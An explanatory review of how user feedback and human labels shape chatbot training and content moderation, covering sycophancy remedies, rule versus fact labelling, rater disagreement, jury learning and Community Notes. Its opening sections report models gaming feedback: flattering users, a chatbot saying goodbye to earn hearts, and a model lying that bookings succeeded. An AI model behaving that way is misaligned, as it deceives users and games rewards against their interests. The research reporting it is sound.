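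The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so these experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. Liu and colleagues' data include praise for harmful replies, which suggests that at least some would.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Nie and colleagues limited the influence of user reactions by using them only to rank candidate replies, not as a direct reward. The models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up supplied additional scores when the system picked the best of several candidates to add to the training data.

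The team also became more careful with reward models in general after its twelfth version failed. A reward model for user conversations scored that version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The team now aims to keep this win rate below 65%. Engagement rose again in later versions, but several things had changed at once, so we cannot tell how much the ranking-only rule contributed. Higher engagement also doesn't show that users were better off.

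Ranking reduces the pressure on a biased score but does not remove the bias. In the first numerical example, all agreeing replies score higher than all correcting ones. If the system writes four replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep an agreeing reply unless all four correct the user. The chance of all four doing so is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so agreement rises from 20% to 59%. The effect should be smaller in Nie and colleagues' system, where user reactions only supplement the annotators' model.

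Developers can also use other rewards to offset one based on user reactions. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the helpfulness and safety models did not fully offset the Love model, even at its smaller weight. The team suggests optimising for hearts only among replies that score well on helpfulness, but did not try this.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which penalizes replies that agree with a false belief. In the first numerical example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reward gap and keep agreement at 20%, however strong the training. They prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in agreement while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. They did not train a chatbot with the penalty, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. A chatbot could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

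Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking.

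Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a reward whose parts developers can inspect. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 in their experiments. A language model scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. They chose the initial weights to match how AI models following the constitution ranked replies, so the study does not test the method on users' reactions.

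The fitted reward for Gemma 3 12B gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. An ordinary reward model could contain the same bias without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Increasing the penalty for sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference shrank for poems and mathematical solutions, which the training had included, and for arguments, which it had not. Some difference remained even with strong penalties.

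The researchers also tested sign constraints, which keep the fitted weights consistent with the constitution by ruling out negative weights for desirable behaviours and positive weights for undesirable ones. The results were qualitatively similar without the constraints, so the study gives little evidence that they add much to a direct penalty. If the rankings favour sycophancy, a constraint will often just set the weight on sycophancy to zero. The reward then neither directly favours sycophancy nor discourages it, and a flattering reply may still gain points on other criteria.

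Limiting the reward to written criteria can itself keep out some biases. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered the rankings to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models acquired much of this bias, while those trained with the criteria changed little, with or without sign constraints. The criteria can measure whether a chatbot treats men and women differently, but not which it favours, so a reward based on them could not easily favour the stereotype.

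In all these experiments, the chatbots learned from a fixed set of candidate replies. A chatbot that keeps generating new replies and training on their scores would have more chances to exploit flaws in the criteria. Meta AI did this when it learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned heart reactions.

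## Asking raters about facts or about rule violations

The earlier cases differed both in who the raters were (experts, crowd workers, forum voters or chatbot users) and in what they were asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, kept the kind of rater the same and changed the question. One group said whether an item had certain features. Another group read a rule that banned those features and said whether the item broke it. Since an item with a banned feature breaks the rule, both groups' answers should have implied the same number of violations, but the answers to the factual question implied more.

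### Four invented rules

The researchers modelled four rules on real ones and collected 2,000 items for each. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features.

| Items and rule | Features that break the rule | Extra violations with the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of outfits, office or school dress code | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
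| Photos of meals, school food policy | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs, apartment building's pet code | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments, online forum's guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

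The 3,373 raters were crowd workers in the United States and Canada. For each item, 20 of them answered yes-or-no questions about the three features without seeing the rule, and a rater's yes to any of them counted as a violation. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Netflix's age-rating tool works like the first method, since taggers record what a film contains and programmed rules turn the tags into a rating.

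According to Zewe's MIT News report, *Study*, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for clothing to 20 for dogs, counting differences in either direction.

Some of the gap could come from errors adding up across questions. If a rater wrongly says yes to each feature 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, three questions will produce at least one wrong yes, and so a false violation, 14% of the time. But the factual group reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the rule group did, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

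Which question raters were asked mattered most for borderline items. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 38% of the meals overall, and on 63% of the meals that had clearly divided the group asked about facts. They differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments overall.

### Why people may be more lenient with a rule

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the rule group answered differently because only it knew that the setting was an office or school. An outfit may seem revealing for an office but not for a night out. They told a third group about the setting but still asked only about features, and this group's answers also differed from the rule group's. For comments, the added context even increased the share of items with a significant difference, from about 4% to 10%.

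On smaller samples, the researchers found no significant effect from asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule, or from asking about the features before the verdict. Differences in the raters' age and gender did not explain the gap either.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they apply a rule, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a wrong description. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability p that a skirt counts as short, and considers a false accusation k times as bad as a missed violation. Reporting a violation then has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and letting it pass has an expected cost of p. The rater should report a violation only if

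p > k/(1 + k)

If a rater thinks a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, they will flag a skirt when they are more than 50% sure it breaks the rule. If they think a false accusation is twice as bad, that threshold rises to 67%, so they will pass the skirts they are between 50% and 67% sure about.

This explanation fits the larger differences on borderline items. It fits the differences between the four rules less well, because the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for clothing and comments, where a verdict more directly judges a person. Features such as "large" and "high sugar content" may just leave more room for doubt. The researchers did not test the explanation directly.

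### What the models learned

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, counting the rule group's answers as correct. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

For comments, switching to a larger language model improved the accuracy of a classifier trained on factual labels by about 2%. Keeping the smaller model and training it on rule labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

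This test assumes that labels should match how people apply the rule. If a school wanted its dress code enforced to the letter, the factual labels might be closer to what it wanted. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people ought to establish the facts first, then apply the rule mechanically, but they point out that many courts and public offices don't work that way.

Even an 8-point gap can affect many people. Suppose a forum receives 2 million comments a day, and 100,000 of them are as debatable as those in the study. Raters who apply the forum's rule would find violations in 20% of these, or 20,000. A model that reproduces the factual answers would flag 28%, or 28,000. If the forum removed every flagged comment, at least 8,000 of the removals each day (about 29%) would be comments that raters applying the rule would have kept. This calculation applies the gap only to the debatable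 comments because the study used comments in which a banned feature was at least arguably present.

Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective as an example of this practice. Its raters judged how toxic a comment was, and forums used the resulting scores to enforce rules. The researchers want developers to publish the exact questions raters were asked, and they want users of a model to test it on labels from people who applied the actual rule. Another possible remedy, mentioned in Zewe's report, is to train a model on plentiful factual labels and then adjust it with a few rule labels.

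### Raters' own views or one standard

Even raters who answer the same question may use different standards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish instructions that invite raters' own views, which they call descriptive, from instructions that impose one standard, which they call prescriptive. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for the factual question.)

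They showed 200 tweets to three groups of 20 British crowd workers. All the tweets had split their original raters two to one.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

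Raters agreed no more when given the short definition than when asked for their own opinions. A developer who gives raters a one- or two-sentence definition may therefore believe the labels follow a common standard when they mostly record personal opinions.

Asking for raters' own views suits a researcher who studies what people find hateful, or a developer who wants to predict how users will react to a decision. Because groups of raters differ, representing a population this way takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Imposing one standard suits a platform that enforces its own policy. This approach needs fewer raters, but somebody has to write guidelines that cover most cases, and the raters have to learn them.

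Disagreement also means different things under the two approaches. If raters are supposed to apply one standard, a disagreement shows that a rater misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the team can fix either. If raters give their own views, a disagreement may be a difference of opinion or a mistake, and the team can't tell which from the labels alone.

Detailed guidelines can make a shared bias worse, because careful raters will all repeat any mistake in them. But outsiders can read published guidelines and object to them, which is much harder to do with thousands of separate opinions.

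A platform that needs labels for removing posts should take both studies into account by giving raters its detailed policy and then asking whether the post breaks it. Röttger and colleagues gave raters detailed guidelines but still asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, which Balagopalan and colleagues count as a factual question.

### Models that read the policy

If detailed guidelines make people apply one standard, a developer could give the same guidelines to a language model and skip the raters. But developers still use labels to build such models. For *Shieldstral* (2026), a small classifier that takes a written description of what to look for, they collected or generated about 54 million training samples.

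In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe how labels can teach a model to read a policy. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and the right answer under that policy. The same post appears with opposite answers under strict and permissive policies, so the model cannot succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

To save work, the team had a language model reword each policy, and an AI labelling tool applied both versions to the same posts. People reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched closely. This finds ambiguous wording with little human review, but if the tool makes the same mistake with both versions, the labels match and nobody reviews the post.

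### Policy as instructions or as examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of telling a model a platform's policy, using posts from the social network Bluesky. In one version, the model received Bluesky's definitions, the reasons behind its rules and detailed instructions for applying them. In the other, it received past moderation decisions, with ten typical posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

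The main test used 1,000 random posts, and the researchers judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
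| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

For the best model, the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 amounts to about one more false alarm. However, with examples, the models had to process many extra posts and images each time. This made Gemma 4 run more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of running Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6.

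Detailed instructions affected models, as they had affected Röttger and colleagues' raters. Models given only short definitions flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged.

When given examples, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 found more of the unsafe posts but also raised more false alarms. One reason may be that the examples included 90 violations, ten for each of nine types, but only 10 safe posts. The researchers also judged that about 16% of a sample of posts Bluesky had labelled as violations were safe, so by their standard the examples contained errors.

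This comparison covers only examples in a prompt, not training on a large set of labels, which OpenAI still recommends considering for complex risks. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a method that uses examples differently, deciding by a vote among past cases. The method detected 90% of hateful items, compared with 85% for a model trained on labels and 65% for one given a fixed set of examples.

### Labels for testing

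Majumdar and colleagues could calculate these scores only because people had labelled the posts. Harmful posts are rare, so these tests need many labels. About 27 of 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a measured recall of 67% is compatible with a true recall of about 48% to 81%. Halving that range would take about 4,000 labelled posts.

The labels were not always clear. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and they at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number they finally judged unsafe. None of the labels came from professional moderators.

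Test labels also have to come from raters who were asked the right question. In the forum example, a model that agreed perfectly with the raters who applied the rule would find 20,000 violations. If the test labels came from raters who were asked the factual question, the model would appear to miss at least 8,000 of 28,000 violations.

Developers need to repeat these tests when the model changes, even if the policy stays the same. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with those of human moderators. In the median community, the March 2023 version flagged 63% of the comments that moderators had removed, and the June version flagged 40%. The models are long out of date, but measuring the change between them required the moderators' decisions.

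### Labels for hard cases

A written policy can be read in several ways, and rating boards that apply a written code still split over some films. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, classified differently. In some cases, Gemma 4 flagged the post under the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 allowed it under an exception. Two researchers then judged which decision was better. The researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27. When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

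Someone with authority over the policy has to decide such cases, because rereading the policy will not settle them. The decision can then become part of the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including four to six short labelled examples from near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

Labelled cases can also correct a classifier built for a different policy. The method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses examples labelled under the new policy to learn when the classifier is likely to be wrong, then reverses its verdicts in those cases. This brought all three classifiers in the study closer to the new policy without retraining.

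### Labels for setting thresholds

Many classifiers return a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which the platform acts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows why accuracy at the default threshold is a poor guide to this choice. Its classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model that reads the policy, had nearly the same F1 score on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%). But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The reasoning models, including DeepSeek, gave scores that were mostly close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also missed many real violations.

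Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false alarms may be more or less common there than in the published test. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If a team labels 100 safe conversations and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags five of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With 1,000 safe conversations and 50 flagged, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%. For a service with a million safe conversations a day, the range from the smaller sample means between 20,000 and 110,000 false alarms a day.

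## Keeping raters' disagreement instead of averaging it away

A combined label does not show who disagreed with it. A developer who keeps only the combined label cannot later check whether the dissenters were careless, held a different view or knew something the majority didn't. Researchers have tried several ways to keep and use that information.

### DICES: 104 ratings for every conversation

Safety datasets usually have three to five ratings per conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which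 left 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India.

Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single yes made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". By this rule, 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and the rest "unsure". Small mistakes add up, as they do with the questions about banned features. A rater who wrongly says yes 1% of the time, independently on each question, will call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

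The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, with Latine raters agreeing most on one measure and White raters on two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of similar ratings, found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race had no clear effect by itself, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A panel of two South Asian and two East Asian raters, two of them women, could therefore lean either way, depending on whether the women are South Asian or East Asian.

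A majority label would hide such differences. Suppose all 23 Black raters and all 22 Latine raters in DICES found a conversation unsafe, and the other 59 raters found it safe. The majority label would be "safe", just as it would be if nobody had objected. With the individual ratings, a developer can see the split and work out how a smaller panel would have voted. A panel of three raters drawn at random from the 104 would call this conversation unsafe by majority vote 40% of the time.

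In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled all 350 conversations. Their label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have noticed dangers that the raters missed, or they may have applied company policy where the raters used their own judgement. A classifier that reproduced the majority's labels would pass about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

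Quality control removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, though the groups are small enough that the difference may be due to chance. Aroyo and colleagues say that distinguishing sincere beliefs from errors needs more work.

### Accuracy when every rater's opinion counts

A platform has to either keep a comment or remove it, so everyone who wanted the other outcome will think the classifier was wrong. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far measured accuracy falls when a classifier is scored against each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority label.

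They first had to separate opinions from slips, using raters who had judged the same comment twice. Let f be the probability that a rater gives an answer other than their usual one. Two answers from the same rater then conflict with probability

2f(1 − f)

In Civil Comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic. This implies that a rating has about a 17.6% chance, f, of differing from the rater's usual answer. The share of "toxic" ratings is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f, where s is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic". When 60% of the ratings are "toxic", s is about 65%.

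Gordon and colleagues tested a popular type of classifier on Civil Comments. Its AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against estimates of raters' stable opinions. Predicting the majority better would hardly help, because a classifier that got every majority label right would reach only 0.734. It would find just 49% of the "toxic" opinions and miss those of people who object to comments the majority accepts.

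The same adjustment made almost no difference when people chose which meaning of a word a sentence used, a task with clear answers. The majority's answer matched 99.7% of stable opinions on that task.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain. A second way of estimating slips, meant for datasets without repeated ratings, gave an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. Neither figure is a strict limit, because AUC measures ranking, and a model that scored comments by the share of people who object could rank them better than one that gives each a plain yes or no. Even with a better ranking, the platform would still have to disappoint one side.

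### Jury learning step by step

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues, an overlapping team, then proposed that developers state openly whose opinions a classifier should follow. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280. The ratings apparently come from the survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which found that LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment.

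The method has four steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. Like a film recommender, it combines the content with what it has learned about the person and the groups they belong to.
2. The operator states the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups. The make-up can depend on the subject, for instance with more women for comments about women.
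3. The system randomly draws people who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

The median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most of the jury. The system also reports how many of the sampled juries would have ruled differently.

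It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a verdict, so an operator can see when a decision depends on a single seat. Suppose one group's predicted ratings average 0.8 and another's average 1.5. With nine jurors from the first group and three from the second, the jury's average is 0.98, so the comment stays. If one seat moves to the second group, the average rises to 1.03 and the comment counts as toxic.

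The predictions were much closer to individual raters' answers than those of an ordinary classifier, especially for Black raters.

| Average error on the 0–4 scale | All raters | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Jury learning | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries for a fictional platform. Compared with the dataset's raters, who were 74% White, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes were concentrated on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, and 37% of the time about the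 rest.

Some of the 13.6% may come from the method rather than the moderators' choices. Jury learning predicted the average of ten actual raters better than the ordinary classifier did, so a simulated jury with the same make-up as the dataset's raters would probably have changed some decisions too. The study also does not show that the new decisions were better, and that would depend on whose view the platform wants to follow.

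### Predicting the raters who dissent

Simulated juries are useful only if the model can predict people who often disagree with the majority. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues tested this with a method called AART in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023). AART represents each comment and each rater as a list of numbers, adds the two lists together and predicts the label from the sum. All raters share one final layer, whereas an earlier method trains a separate one for each rater.

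The team compared the quarter of raters who agreed with the majority least often to all the other raters, and did the same for the quarter who had rated the fewest items. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each quarter and the other raters, so a smaller gap is better. The dialect tweets come from the experiment by Sap and colleagues.

| Raters and dataset | Trained on majority labels | Separate layer per rater | AART |
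|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent dissenters, offensive tweets | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Frequent dissenters, irony | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Frequent dissenters, dialect tweets | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Few ratings, offensive tweets | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Few ratings, irony | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Few ratings, dialect tweets | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both methods that model individual raters worked better for dissenters than training on majority labels did, though only slightly better on irony. AART's advantage over the earlier method was with people who had rated few items. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish unreliable raters from people who sincerely disagree. If a careless rater often contradicts the majority, the model may learn to predict that rater's careless labels.

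*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the spread of answers or each rater's own answer. One team found that language models predicted an individual rater's answers effectively when given examples of that person's earlier ratings (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Combining those individual predictions also produced competitive predictions of the spread of answers. Another team added raters' personal details to a smaller model and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most.

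The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so success on them may not carry over to moral judgements. Two of them had only four raters, who each labelled up to 500 items. That is far more information about each person than most toxicity datasets contain.

### Objections to simulated juries

Most people in the jury learning dataset rated only 20 comments. If 5% of comments are about religion, 36% of people who rate 20 random comments will see none of them. The model then has to predict these people's views on religion from those of similar people, and an unusual combination of opinions can disappear. The small error for each racial group is an average, so it does not rule this out.

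Data are scarcest for small groups, which the moderators most wanted to add. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the requested types of juror because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of identities. The recorded identities may also be wrong, so a seat reserved for one group may go to someone outside it. Zhang and colleagues report that some crowd workers misrepresent themselves to qualify for more tasks, for example by claiming to live in the US.

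Choosing jurors by race or gender also risks treating everyone in a group as having the same opinion. Jury learning partly avoids this by modelling individuals. The ordinary classifier had an average error of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a version given only people's groups and 0.61 for the full model, so about 70% of the improvement came from information about individuals. But an operator who reserves three seats for Black jurors still assumes race is a good guide to the missing viewpoint, when religion or experience of harassment may matter more for some comments.

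The operator also has a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could leave out a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries and let people challenge it, and they warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Ordinary training labels involve a similar but less visible choice. A developer who trains on this dataset's majority labels is in effect using a jury that is 74% White, perhaps without knowing it.

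### Community Notes

On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are, without anyone having to choose a jury. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, report that Meta was planning a similar system to replace its partnership with US fact-checkers, and that YouTube had begun developing a crowdsourced one.

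The core model explains each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + l + h + v × w

Here μ is the overall mean, l is the rater's leniency and h is the note's helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, v, matches the note's, w. The system estimates these values from the pattern of ratings, without data on anyone's politics. Two people who like the same notes get similar values of v.

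Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and there are two opposing sides, A and B.

| | Note that pleases side A | Note that pleases both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from side A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from side B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plain average if 90% of raters are on side A | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Effect of matching viewpoints | +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B | 0 |
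| Helpfulness, h | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first note has the higher plain average because side A has more raters. The model attributes most of side A's enthusiasm for it to shared viewpoint, so the second note has the higher h. Whether a note appears depends only on h, because leniency describes the rater and the match describes which side the note pleases. Extra votes from side A therefore do little to improve the first note's chance of appearing.

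This protection can make notes slow to appear. Suppose only side A has rated a note so far, and everyone gave it a 1. The 0.5 above the mean could come from helpfulness or from shared viewpoint. The fitting procedure penalises large values, especially for helpfulness. If the helpfulness penalty is five times as heavy, the fit with the lowest total penalty assigns only 0.08 to helpfulness and 0.42 to viewpoint. Even an excellent note then needs ratings from side B before it can appear.

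Some accurate notes may never appear. The first note in the table could be entirely true and still get a low score because side B dislikes it. MIT Sloan cites a study of COVID-19 vaccine information in which Community Notes agreed with expert judgement about 97.5% of the time. Notes can be this accurate and still miss most misleading posts. If 1,000 misleading posts led to 80 visible notes and 78 were right, the notes would be 97.5% accurate, but 92% of the posts would have no note.

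Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. If half of side B's raters conspired to give the second note a 0, side B's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and h would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Members of side A could also rate other notes as side B would until the system placed them on side B, and then praise a note that favours side A. This takes more effort than voting many times, because each account has to build up a record first.

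A developer could use h as a training label, but the model would then learn what both sides accept, which is a narrower target than what is right or true. An unpopular moral view scores low even if there are good reasons for it, and so does nonsense. Like averaging, the method also keeps any bias that both sides share.

### Whose decisions people accept

A platform also needs users to accept its decisions, even those they dislike. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users decisions to keep or remove highly contested posts. They told participants that each decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users, but had assigned both the decision and its supposed source at random. Participants then answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, for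 a total score of 5 to 25.

Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to score highest, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Their 1.0-point lead over paid contractors was not statistically significant. About half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but participants most often chose experts as the most trustworthy. Agreement with the decision affected scores more than who had made it, with each step up in agreement adding about 1.9 points.

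Martel and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans about panels that decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. They told participants to imagine disagreeing with the panel's decision, because that is when acceptance matters most.

| Who decides | Average legitimacy, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nationally representative jury of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
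| Politically balanced jury of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Politically balanced jury of three | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury of three | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The public can thus rate lay juries as highly as experts if the juries are large enough, qualified and allowed to discuss their decisions. Increasing a jury's size from 30 to 3,000 brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed their decisions, while Democrats preferred the experts.

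These ratings may not apply to jury learning, because participants judged panels of real people who could look up information, while a simulated jury is software that predicts what people would say. Users might see it as just another algorithm, and participants rated algorithms barely higher than a coin flip. Martel and colleagues suggest that experts or well-qualified lay panels could instead help set the standards for training and testing algorithms. But a jury that people accept is not necessarily more accurate. Participants liked juries that discuss their decisions, but the evidence is mixed on whether discussion improves a group's judgement, since members can pass on their mistakes.
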